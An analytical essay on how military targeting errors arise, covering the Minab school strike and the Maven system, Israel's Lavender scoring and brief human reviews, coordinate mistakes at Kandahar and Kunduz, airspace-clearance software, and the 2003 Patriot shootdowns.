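On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, during classes. Amnesty International (2026) notes that air strikes across the country had begun at 9.45 in the morning, and that the provincial governor put the strike on the school at 10.45. The missiles were Tomahawks, long-range American cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026) reports that United Nations investigators found that the school building itself was the intended point of impact, and that the missiles were not stray shots at the neighbouring naval base.

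The building had once been part of the base, which belonged to the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016 a fence separated the school from the base, and the school had its own entrance. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had also been online for years. But the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, supplied Centcom with data that still showed the building as part of the base. Officers at Centcom used this data to create the strike coordinates, as The New York Times (2026) reported in March from the preliminary investigation.

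At least one analyst had noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool was not connected to the official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), so the note never reached the people who built the strike list. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Decoder reports that MIDB's automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and that people reviewed the building several times without updating the record.

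As the war approached, analysts hurried to update the records of thousands of targets. They began with those they thought most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites and aircraft, and mostly finished these in time. CNN found that fixed sites came later and went largely unverified, as Aydogan (2026) reports in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*. This order was a sensible way to protect American forces, since launchers move around and buildings don't, but it left the oldest information on the places where civilians were most likely to have moved in.

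The targeting software flagged old records that needed to be verified again, according to CNN's sources, whose account was relayed by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. A senior officer had to approve a flagged target before it could go on the list. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings, and two sources told CNN they did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war (CNN text via KEYT). The sources also said this decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

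Having these commanders in the loop did not help, because they gave approval without having anyone do the check that the warning required. The public accounts also don't include how many records carried a warning. If only a few did, the commanders ignored an unusual signal, but if most did, the warning would have done little to show which targets were worst, and re-verifying them all would have meant a later or much smaller attack.

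The site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, which included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the Los Angeles Times that some Centcom personnel relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why the personnel expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract says.

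After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon built up teams that map where civilians are and suggest ways to attack that are less dangerous to them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut these teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. Because of these cuts, the Minab site also went without the teams' review, which had become routine but was not mandatory. The officials could not say whether the review would have exposed the mistake.

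According to the UN investigators, the first missile hit the lower floor and the second shortly afterward hit the upper floor, where children had moved. *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis published by Just Security in the early months of the war, counts three missiles. It describes the principal leading pupils to a prayer room and phoning parents to collect them before the second missile hit that room. It also raises the question of whether anyone looked at the result of the first missile before the others arrived, or whether they were programmed in advance. If the Tomahawks followed a fixed plan, no one had the chance to stop after a bad first round, as an artillery observer does.

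### The death toll and the official findings

Iranian state media first reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed, but later counts are lower. Minab's prosecutor gave a total of 156, including 120 schoolchildren and 26 teachers, while independent investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. The news outlet Drop Site, whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and rescuers, has figures that match the prosecutor's, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), a radio interview from October. The toll is fairly well established at about 156 or 157. The Los Angeles Times calls the strike the deadliest American targeting error of the century for children.

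The most detailed official finding so far comes from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported in September 2026. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and the mission held that American forces had failed to do so. It found that they acted recklessly, "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*), but did not conclude that they knew they were attacking a school. The investigators interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, videos and weapon fragments, but Washington did not answer their three letters, so they could establish what hit the school much more firmly than what the American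 officers knew.

The Pentagon's own investigation began in March, under a general from outside Centcom. Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, acknowledged in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In September, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the report had been almost complete for months. The Straits Times reported in October, in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, that Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. No release had been reported by early December. The United States had not publicly accepted responsibility when the UN mission issued its report.

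### Whether old data or the pace of planning was to blame

Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blame the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. They say analysts missed changes in the satellite images or failed to add what they knew to the database. On this view, AI might have prevented the strike, since even a search of Iranian business listings turned up the school. A precedent from 1999 involved no modern AI: American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners had relied on an outdated map.

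Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first head of the Pentagon's Project Maven, also holds people responsible. According to The Decoder, he told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he added that targeting had withered as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. If he is right, Centcom would have struggled to staff a thorough review of 1,000 targets even with more time.

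The officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation put more weight on the pace of planning. They described an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than a single catastrophic one. The administration wanted an overwhelming first day, and the urgency left less time to finalise targets. Old information, staff cuts and reliance on AI also contributed. On this view, the record had been wrong for years and became deadly when planners put it on a list too long to check.

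These explanations are compatible, since the old record explains why the building was a candidate, and the rush may explain why nobody removed it. They differ over whether more time would have saved the school. The earlier reviews suggest it might not have, because reviewers who weren't under the pressure of a coming war still left the record unchanged. But the analyst in 2019 noticed the changes, and imagery from December 2025 shows dozens of people who seem to be playing in the school yard, so someone comparing a new image with the old record would have had a good chance of seeing the problem. The warning called for such a check, and CNN's sources say that commanders skipped it to save time.

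The pace of planning is therefore the better explanation of why the error survived, though the evidence for it comes from anonymous officials. Some of them may want to direct the blame at their superiors or at a supplier. Four kinds of records would help to settle the question:

- The approval log would show who overrode the warning on this record, when, and how many others the same person approved that day.
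- Maven's usage data, if the system keeps it, would show how long each reviewer had the package open and whether the warning was visible there.
- The vetting file would show whether anyone vetted this target. The Decoder reports that this remains unclear, although a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this optional step on the first day of a campaign.
- The rest of the strike list would show how often unrefreshed records were wrong compared with refreshed ones.

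The Pentagon could also run an experiment in which analysts review a sample of old records they haven't seen, including some known errors. One group would have two minutes per record and the other an hour. If only the group with an hour catches most of the errors, time was the main problem. If both groups approve the errors, the problem is the data available to analysts or how they use it, and slowing the campaign would not have prevented the mistake.

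One finding in the UN report complicates both explanations. According to The Straits Times, the mission found that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas most of the American accounts describe a fixed installation from an old list. If there was also a recent report about a commander, somebody had a new reason to attack the site and presumably a new occasion to look at it.

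The public evidence does not show that AI misidentified the building. People had classified it, correctly at first, long before Maven existed. Just Security suggests that a system that imports old labels without verifying them gives an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". This fits the report that some staff expected Maven to catch such mistakes, and it fits research on automation bias. Maven may also have contributed by working as intended, because planners who can prepare a list in minutes can plan for more targets.

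After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Such a tool would probably have helped at Minab with access to the 2019 note or recent images. But a warning about the record already existed, so another warning helps only if commanders act on it or the software blocks the target until somebody checks it. The tool could also strengthen the belief that Maven does the checking.

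### Lavender and the 20-second review

A new photograph could have corrected the Minab record, which concerned a place. Israel's Lavender system concerned people, and a photograph usually can't show whether someone belongs to an armed group. *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes the system based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza.

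According to these officers, Lavender learned from data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad and looked for similar patterns among the rest of Gaza's population. Signs of membership included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months. The system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers set the threshold score for potential targets and could lengthen the list by lowering it. At its longest, the list had about 37,000 names.

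About two weeks into the war, the officers said, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after staff had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system about 90% accurate. If the same rate held for the whole list, around 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were not militants. The number could be higher, because the sample tested only the threshold in use at the time, and a lower threshold lets in weaker matches. The officers said the system sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives, whose communications resembled those of militants. It could also mark someone who had been given a militant's old phone.

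After the approval, officers no longer had to examine the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had chosen someone. One officer told Abraham of spending about 20 seconds on each target, reviewing dozens a day, and adding nothing as a human except a stamp of approval. The main check was whether the target was a man, since the militant groups have no women in their military wings. This check catches women selected by mistake, but not men selected by mistake, such as a civil defence worker with a suspicious pattern of calls.

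The review load doesn't explain why the check was so short. Checking sixty targets for 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, but one officer working a ten-hour day could have given each target ten minutes. Examining all 37,000 names for ten minutes each would have taken more than 6,000 person-hours, or about 60 officers working ten hours a day for ten days, which is a large effort but feasible for an army at war. Abraham's sources described constant pressure from above to produce more targets, and a policy that treated a known rate of error as acceptable. In that situation, software that saves time does not lead to longer reviews unless somebody orders them.

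A target's location was another source of error. A system called "Where's Daddy?" tracked people on the list and alerted officers when they came home, and the air force then often bombed the house. Sometimes hours passed between the alert and the bomb, and the target had left but the family was still there. This could happen even when the target was correctly identified, because nobody checked again before the strike. The officers said that in the first weeks of the war, the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant.

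The Israeli military rejected much of this account in a statement that The Guardian published in April 2024. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people the army may attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions in international law and in the military's own directives. It also denied having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

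Part of this dispute is about words, since a database that combines sources and attaches a score to each person could fit both descriptions. The dispute about the reviews is more substantial. The military described what its rules require, and the officers described what they did, so both could be telling the truth if the rules went unenforced. The accounts of six officers with direct experience are significant evidence, though the officers are anonymous and may not represent every unit. The military could do much to resolve this by releasing a sample of its review records, showing how long the analyst spent on each target, which sources the analyst opened, and how often the analyst rejected a name. The rejection rate matters because an analyst who rejects almost nobody from a list that is 10% wrong is not providing a useful check.

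## Errors in coordinates and in clearance to fire

A weapon can hit the wrong place even if the reviewer approved the right target. After approval, the target's coordinates pass through several people and devices as a string of digits, and a friendly command post's coordinates look much like an enemy's. Clearance of fires should catch an error in the coordinates, but the staff who clear a shot often work from the same digits as the people who aim it.

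*The Wrong Target* (Rasmussen, 2007) cites a rough analysis of friendly-fire incidents from the Second World War to the American invasion of Panama in 1989, in which aircraft hitting troops on the ground accounted for 37% of incidents and artillery and other indirect fire for 36%. Satellite-guided bombs, which came into wide use in the 1990s, changed how these accidents happen. The crew no longer has to find the target with the aircraft's own sensors. Nobody can correct the bomb after release, so it will strike the coordinates it was given even if they are wrong.

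### The GPS receiver near Kandahar

On 5 December 2001, American special forces and their Afghan allies were fighting the Taliban north of Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan. An Air Force combat controller, who directs aircraft from the ground, asked a B-52 bomber to hit a Taliban outpost. The 2,000-pound bomb instead landed on the allies' own command post, killing three American soldiers and five Afghan fighters and injuring 38 others, though Rasmussen gives a higher Afghan toll.

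At first the bomb seemed to have missed. It was a JDAM, an ordinary bomb with a tail kit that steers it to a set of coordinates, normally to within 13 metres. PBS NewsHour's *Three U.S. Soldiers Killed in "Friendly Fire" Incident* (2001) relayed a Pentagon statement that it had fallen about 100 metres from friendly fighters. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why 'smart' bombs don't end friendly fire* listed possible causes including wrong coordinates from the ground, a crew mistake in entering them, a guidance failure and a bent tail fin.

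Three months later, a senior defence official told The Washington Post that the bomb had gone exactly where the controller had sent it (Loeb, 2002, *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery*). According to the official, the controller had used a handheld GPS receiver to direct a Navy F/A-18 at the Taliban outpost, giving the latitude and longitude in degrees, minutes and seconds. Minutes later, the B-52 crew needed the position in decimal degrees, so the controller calculated it again and recorded it. Then the receiver's battery died. After the battery was changed, the receiver automatically came back on showing its own location. The controller, who didn't know it would do this, mistook the numbers on the screen for the outpost's position and passed them to the bomber.

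The receiver worked as designed. By default it shows its own position at start-up, which is useful to a soldier who is lost but dangerous in the middle of a target calculation. Both positions have the same format, so the soldier could not tell from the digits that they now described a different place.

The change of format made the mistake harder to notice because the controller could not compare the new coordinates with the earlier ones digit by digit. Converting between formats can also introduce errors. As a hypothetical example, a latitude of 32 degrees 30 minutes is 32.5 in decimal degrees, and someone who types it as 32.30 moves the target by about 22 kilometres. There is no evidence that the controller made this kind of error.

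A read-back by the bomber crew would not have helped, since nobody had misheard anything. Three other checks might have worked:

- The controller could have compared the screen with the position recorded before the battery died, if that record was on paper or otherwise still available.
- Somebody could have converted the F/A-18's coordinates into decimal degrees and compared them with the B-52's.
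- The controller or the crew could have compared the target with the controller's own position. The distance would have been close to zero, while military officials told The Christian Science Monitor that friendly troops should be at least a quarter of a mile from a bomb this large.

The last check is the easiest to automate, since it needs only two positions and a minimum distance. It also works when the user has no reason to suspect a fault.

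The account comes from one anonymous official, and the command running the war had not yet released its investigation. But it is a better explanation than a random guidance failure for why an accurate weapon landed on the command post. The official called the error understandable under stress and considered it a training problem. Training would help, but a controller in a battle may forget what happens after a battery change. A receiver that restarted with an empty target field would guard against the error even if the controller forgot.

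### The Fort Drum artillery accident

On 20 March 2002, two high-explosive howitzer shells landed about a mile and a half short of their target and exploded near a tent at Fort Drum, New York, where soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division were eating breakfast. The shells killed two soldiers and wounded 13, according to AccessWDUN's *Second soldier dies after artillery shell accident near mess tent*. The soldiers were about 200 yards from the edge of the target area, according to the Associated Press' *Training accident kills one soldier, injures 14 others* (2002).

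The Defense Department expected its investigation to take six to nine months, and the news reports that week gave no cause. Since both shells fell far short, an error common to both, such as a wrong propellant charge or barrel elevation, is more likely than ordinary scatter.

Clearance of fires is unlikely to catch a wrong gun setting because the staff check where the shell is supposed to land. These shells missed by about eight times the 300-metre buffer that the Army recommended for cannon. Somebody has to compare the gun's actual settings with the target before the gun fires to catch such an error.

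Lessons from artillery accidents have also spread slowly. The manager who took over responsibility for the Marine Corps' M198 howitzer in October 2001 found no central method for reviewing accidents. Units fixed problems locally (Walton, 2002, *Risk management identifies problems, offers solutions in artillery field*). A unit can therefore be surprised by a default or a confusing screen that another unit has already learned to work around.

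### The Kunduz hospital strike

On 3 October 2015, a U.S. AC-130 gunship, an aircraft that circles a target and fires from its side, attacked a trauma centre that the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) ran in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan. The crew had watched the centre for 68 minutes before attacking, so the Americans had plenty of time to find the mistake. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) counted at least 30 dead and 37 wounded. MSF later raised the number of deaths to 42, according to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

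The intended target was an Afghan intelligence compound, about 400 metres from the hospital, that Afghan special forces planned to clear of Taliban fighters. Their American partners were in a police compound about 500 metres from the target and could not see it. The American ground commander spoke to the gunship through a joint terminal attack controller, who directs air strikes from the ground.

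| Local time, 2–3 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:47 | Staff email the hospital's location to the gunship, which never receives it |
| About 01:00 | The crew begins watching the hospital |
| 02:07 | The crew radios the target's coordinates to headquarters, and nobody acknowledges them |
| 02:08 | The gunship opens fire |
| 02:19 | MSF and UN staff begin telling American commands that the hospital is under attack |
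| 02:33 | An officer tells the operations centre that the gunship is hitting the hospital |
| 02:38 | The gunship stops firing after 211 rounds |

The gunship had taken off 69 minutes early to help troops under attack, without the usual briefing or any map of protected sites. Its data link then failed, so it could not receive email. The staff who sent the hospital's location did not confirm that the crew had received it or try to pass it by radio.

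The controller gave the crew correct coordinates for the intelligence compound. But a threat from the ground had forced the gunship into an orbit from which it could locate targets less precisely. A pointing error of one degree, for example, moves a camera's view by about 175 metres at a distance of ten kilometres, and by more if the camera looks across the ground at a shallow angle. When the crew entered the coordinates, the camera pointed at an open field about 330 metres from the compound. The crew searched nearby for something that looked more like the target and found the hospital. The fire control officer then replaced the correct target position in the aircraft's system with the hospital's position.

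The navigator told the controller that the coordinates led to a field and that there was a large compound 300 metres to the southwest. The ground commander asked the Afghans, and the controller confirmed the compound 15 seconds later. The controller did not say that nobody on the ground could see the compound. The crew did not pass on the hospital's coordinates, which the ground force could have compared with those of the target.

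The best chance to correct the error came when the gunship moved directly over the city and its sensors became more accurate. The television camera operator entered the original coordinates again, and this time the camera showed the intelligence compound. The operator told the crew and asked to make sure they had the right place. The navigator replied "Copy" but then told the controller that the coordinates led to an open field, as they had on the first attempt.

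After that, the crew relied on verbal descriptions. The Afghans described the target to the commander through an interpreter, and the controller radioed the crew that it had an outer wall, several buildings and an arch-shaped gate on the north side. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, whereas the intelligence compound had a vehicle gate only on the south. One crew member later wrote that they had then known "with 100% certainty" that the camera was on the target. The crew also asked whether the target was the T-shaped building, and the controller, again relying on the Afghans, said yes.

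The decision to fire was also unsound. The commander believed the Afghan convoy was under fire near the target, but it was about nine kilometres away and nobody was shooting at it. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan found that the commander's intent went beyond the self-defence rules under which the controller authorised the strike. Correct coordinates would have spared the hospital, but the strike would still have lacked proper authority.

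Checking the target's position against the no-strike list would have revealed the error at once. The hospital had been on the list, with the correct coordinates, since October 2014, but the crew had no ready access to the list. Headquarters had it but received a usable report of the target's coordinates only seconds before the attack, if at all. At best, its staff were on the loop with less than a minute to object, and the crew fired without waiting for a reply.

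Even after MSF called, the staff took time to connect the hospital's position with the target's. They got the target's coordinates from the crew, but two minutes later they asked the crew to verify that there was no damage to the hospital "to the south", evidently assuming that the gunship was firing at something else. The crew answered that all the rounds were landing in and around the T-shaped building. An officer first stated plainly what was happening 14 minutes after MSF's first call.

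CENTCOM (2016) attributed the strike to human errors, compounded by failures of process and equipment, and said that fatigue had contributed. Afterwards, commanders had the no-strike list loaded onto aircraft before take-off so that crews would depend less on communications in flight. This would have helped at Kunduz if the crew or the software had checked the target against the list, but not at Minab, where the record described a school as part of a naval base.

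### Why clearing the airspace takes time

Artillery fired at the correct target can also hit a friendly aircraft on the way. A shell or rocket follows a high arc, and helicopters, drones and jets may be crossing the same airspace. An aircraft and a projectile conflict only if they could be at the same place and height at the same time, so the staff must know when the projectile will pass each point on its path and where every aircraft will be.

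People who find a conflict between a shot and an aircraft's route can delay the shot, move the aircraft, or pick a gun whose shells take another path. Suppose a rocket would cross a drone's route 20 seconds after launch, and the drone will leave that area in two minutes. Waiting solves the problem unless the target is a howitzer that will leave in three minutes and could be gone before the rocket lands. Moving the drone may be quicker, but somebody has to reach its operator, who may belong to another unit or service.

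The artillery staff cannot clear a fire mission alone because other organisations set many of the restrictions. Ezekannagha's article for the Lieber Institute explains that clearance takes longer when the information is spread over several systems or people update it by hand. If the staff do not know exactly where an aircraft is, they have to keep a large block of airspace clear for longer than the aircraft needs it.

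### ASTARTE and the Army's newer airspace software

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution (ASTARTE) programme in 2021 to speed up this work. Raytheon developed the software, which combines data from existing command systems into a live picture of the airspace over an Army division. It also predicts how aircraft and weapons will use that airspace and prepares options for the staff.

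DARPA (2023) describes how the system's route planner for aircraft works. Army planning software sends the planner a start point, an end point, a range of heights and the required timing. The planner checks possible routes against the restricted blocks of air and the times when each restriction applies, then returns a complete path through or around them. An aircraft can therefore cross a block before the artillery needs it, instead of flying around it. In a simulated battle at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, in late 2022, the planner produced complex alternatives "in seconds".

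In another experiment, soldiers and Air Force staff used ASTARTE with both simulated data and live data from Red Flag, a large air combat exercise. They relied much less on their older systems than in previous tests and reported understanding better how the software worked, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force, Army Battle Labs work with DARPA on ASTARTE*. The developers had put more emphasis on showing how the software generates its options, so a supervisor can check more than the final answer. Raytheon (2025) announced that it had also demonstrated ASTARTE with several military command systems at an Army exercise that year. None of these accounts includes a rate of missed conflicts, so they are better evidence of speed and usability than of safety.

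The Army has since tested a separate set of programs, the Realtime Airspace Management Suite (RAMS), within its new command network. RAMS puts flight corridors, artillery missions and the locations of friendly units on one screen and calculates conflicts from live data. *When Seconds Count* (Ballew, 2026) reports that at Project Convergence Capstone 6 in July 2026, RAMS cut the time to resolve conflicts from more than 45 minutes for a well-trained staff to under five.

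This is a large improvement, but the 45 minutes probably cover more than clearing one shot, since whole artillery missions in Proctor's training rotations took far less time. Five minutes is still too long for the quickest counterfire. Ballew does not give times for individual missions or the number of conflicts RAMS missed.

Software that compares positions cannot warn about an aircraft missing from its data. The U.S. Air Force's *Joint Battle Labs assess DARPA program, reduce joint-fires execution time* (2022) reports that an ASTARTE test in August 2022 sent simulated aircraft positions from Nevada to the Army's airspace system in Kansas, and that the test succeeded because every friendly track arrived. In combat, jamming may interrupt that connection, or a small unit may launch a drone without reporting it. The screen may then show clear air only because data are missing. Old data cause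 a similar problem. A helicopter flying at 70 metres a second is more than four kilometres from the position it reported a minute ago.

Software that enforces outdated no-fire zones will delay safe missions. During the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, dispersed units set up thousands of no-fire zones around themselves. Rasmussen notes that these zones did not move with the units and that many stayed in place after the units had left. A staff that sees many false conflicts from outdated zones may start overriding real ones.

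The reduced use of older systems in the ASTARTE experiment saves time, but an operator who no longer looks at the older display loses a chance to notice an aircraft that the new one does not show. The older display is a useful second check only if it gets its data from a different source.

### Why repeated checks can miss the same error

Suppose three people check a target, and each overlooks one error in ten. If they use separate information and make their mistakes independently, all three will overlook only one error in a thousand. But if they all start from the same wrong coordinates, each can do the check perfectly and the error will still go through, no matter how many people sign off.

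The same applies to machines. Rasmussen recounts that in February 2001, more than 20 satellite-guided glide weapons missed Iraqi air-defence sites in the same direction and by the same distance. This pattern points to an error that all the weapons shared, which the crews could not have discovered by comparing the weapons' calculations.

People can also appear to confirm each other when neither has independent knowledge. At Kunduz, the crew took the controller's answers as confirmation from someone who knew the target. The ground commander thought the crew's observations matched what the Afghans had said. Each side became more confident, although neither had compared the building's coordinates with the target's.

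Digital links remove a common source of error because nobody has to copy or retype a position, but they also remove the step at which an operator would see it. If a restarted receiver entered its own location as the target, a fully connected system could send it unchanged to the gun. Software that converts coordinates automatically would prevent format errors but would not detect that the position was for the wrong place. It helps to keep the original value visible, with its source and time, and to require a reason when somebody replaces it. The fire control officer's update at Kunduz would then have appeared as a move of several hundred metres from the coordinates the ground force had supplied.

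A useful last check brings in a fact that the earlier steps did not use. For example, before release, a bomber crew can tell the controller the distance and direction from the friendly position to the target. A controller who can see the enemy outpost on a ridge two kilometres to the north will notice if the crew reports a distance of zero. The exchange takes a few seconds, but the crew must get the friendly position from a separate report, because it cannot calculate a distance from the target position alone.

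## Automatic engagement in air defence and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Artillery staff can hold their fire when they are unsure about an aircraft, but an air-defence crew often can't safely wait, because the object on the screen may be a missile that will hit the crew, or the troops it protects, within a minute. Armed forces therefore automated the decision to fire in air defence well before they did so in artillery. The best-documented example is Patriot, the U.S. Army's main air- and missile-defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, and several investigations followed.

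### Why missile defence came first

Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student project at MIT, put the flight time of an Iraqi Al Samoud missile at three to four minutes. Detecting the launch takes about 20 seconds, and choosing a launcher and loading data into the interceptor takes another 20. Suppose the interceptor then flies for 30 seconds and must hit the missile 20 seconds before it would land, so that a chemical warhead breaks up high in the air. For a three-minute flight, this leaves:

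180 − 20 − 20 − 30 − 20 = 90 seconds

Bertuccelli allows the crew 10 to 60 seconds to identify a target, so a crew can handle one missile. If four arrive together and the crew checks them in turn, it has about 22 seconds for each. If it also detects them a minute late because no other sensor reported the launch, it has less than eight seconds each. Automatic engagement saves this time because the system can fire without waiting for the crew to identify the target.

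Close-in guns have the least time to engage. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, is a last defence against missiles that other weapons have missed. If such a gun opens fire at two kilometres on a missile flying at 300 metres a second, the missile is less than seven seconds from the ship, and the bullets need part of that time to reach it. Nobody can investigate a doubtful target that quickly. The crew's main decision is whether to switch the gun to automatic, and they have to make it beforehand, based on what else is flying nearby.

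Before Patriot, the Army's Missile Minder, a command-post system, could already generate the orders for an air battle automatically. Patriot put some of this logic into the weapon itself, as Hawley and colleagues describe. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) reports that he later learned from one of the contractor's engineers that they had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Friendly aircraft were of little concern at that height, but Patriot works lower down, where they fly.

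### How Patriot classifies and engages a target

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station with two operators. The tactical control officer identifies targets and decides whether to engage, while an assistant helps with the tracks and fires the missiles. Several batteries report to a battalion command post.

The radar tracks an object, and the computer calculates its height, speed and path. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) explains that the computer uses this information to tell aircraft from missiles and one type of missile from another. The battery also checks the object using identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio system that recognises friendly aircraft by their coded reply. A missing reply counts towards classifying the object as hostile, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder doesn't reply either.

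The computer also predicts where a ballistic missile will land. This affects the missile's ranking, since one heading for a defended base matters more than one heading for empty desert. In 2003, Patriot units left six Iraqi missiles alone because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

Operators see each track as a symbol on a map, coloured green for friendly, amber for unknown or red for hostile. The symbol shows the computer's classification but not how close the decision was. To see whether a supposed missile is flying as slowly as an aircraft, an operator has to select the track and open more data.

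In semi-automatic mode, the system can't fire until an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is on the loop. In either mode, the operator can abort a missile in flight, but must notice the mistake within the missile's short flight time. Hawley's main criticism is that automatic mode gives the operator few ways to influence an engagement without taking over completely.

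When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was that crews should not use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley writes that apparent success made the Army complacent, but the Army's trust in automatic mode may have rested largely on interceptions that never happened. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* recounts that the Army first claimed Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds and later cut the claim to 24, while a congressional study found good evidence for four at most.

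According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot's job in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

### The British Tornado, 23 March

At 2.48 in the morning on 23 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's display had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which blamed the misidentification partly on very broad classification criteria. The criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the types Iraq might have, and the Tornado met them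 as it began its descent.

The Tornado's IFF did not reply to the battery's encrypted query, probably because its power supply had failed. Some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit, so the crew did not know about the fault and could not follow the procedure for flying without IFF. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. Those codes would have helped only if the Tornado's equipment for that mode had still been working.

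The battery was nearly isolated because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It reached its battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different intervals, such as the whole approach and the time left once the symbol appeared. The crew chose to fire, as its training and the rules on self-defence allowed. The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. But waiting could have killed the crew if the aircraft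 had really been a missile.

U.S. Central Command found no negligence and attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, including a return route planned without taking the Patriot batteries into account. The British explanation is more convincing, because a broken transponder is an ordinary fault that the rest of the system should have tolerated.

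### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar, 24 March

A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but injured no one, the Associated Press reported. Some accounts date the incident to 25 March, the day Central Command announced it.

The confirmed misidentification in this case was the pilot's. The Defense Science Board writes that the pilot's side thought the battery was an enemy missile site. It is less clear how Patriot had classified the F-16 and whether its IFF was working. The Los Angeles Times described the radar lock as preparation for a launch, but a lock does not prove that the battery was about to fire.

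The crew's role is also uncertain. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims, without giving a source, that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic. If so, nobody was at the console to veto a launch, and the crew's last decision about its use was to leave the system in that mode.

Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth as writing that many allied pilots considered Patriot more dangerous to them than any Iraqi missile system. The Air Force said the F-16 pilot who hit a Patriot radar had not known that it was American, but another F-16 pilot was relieved that one fewer radar could target them.

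### The Navy F/A-18, 2 April

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had units put their launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. The system could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". The check was useful only if everyone understood that returning a launcher to "ready" could cause it to fire.

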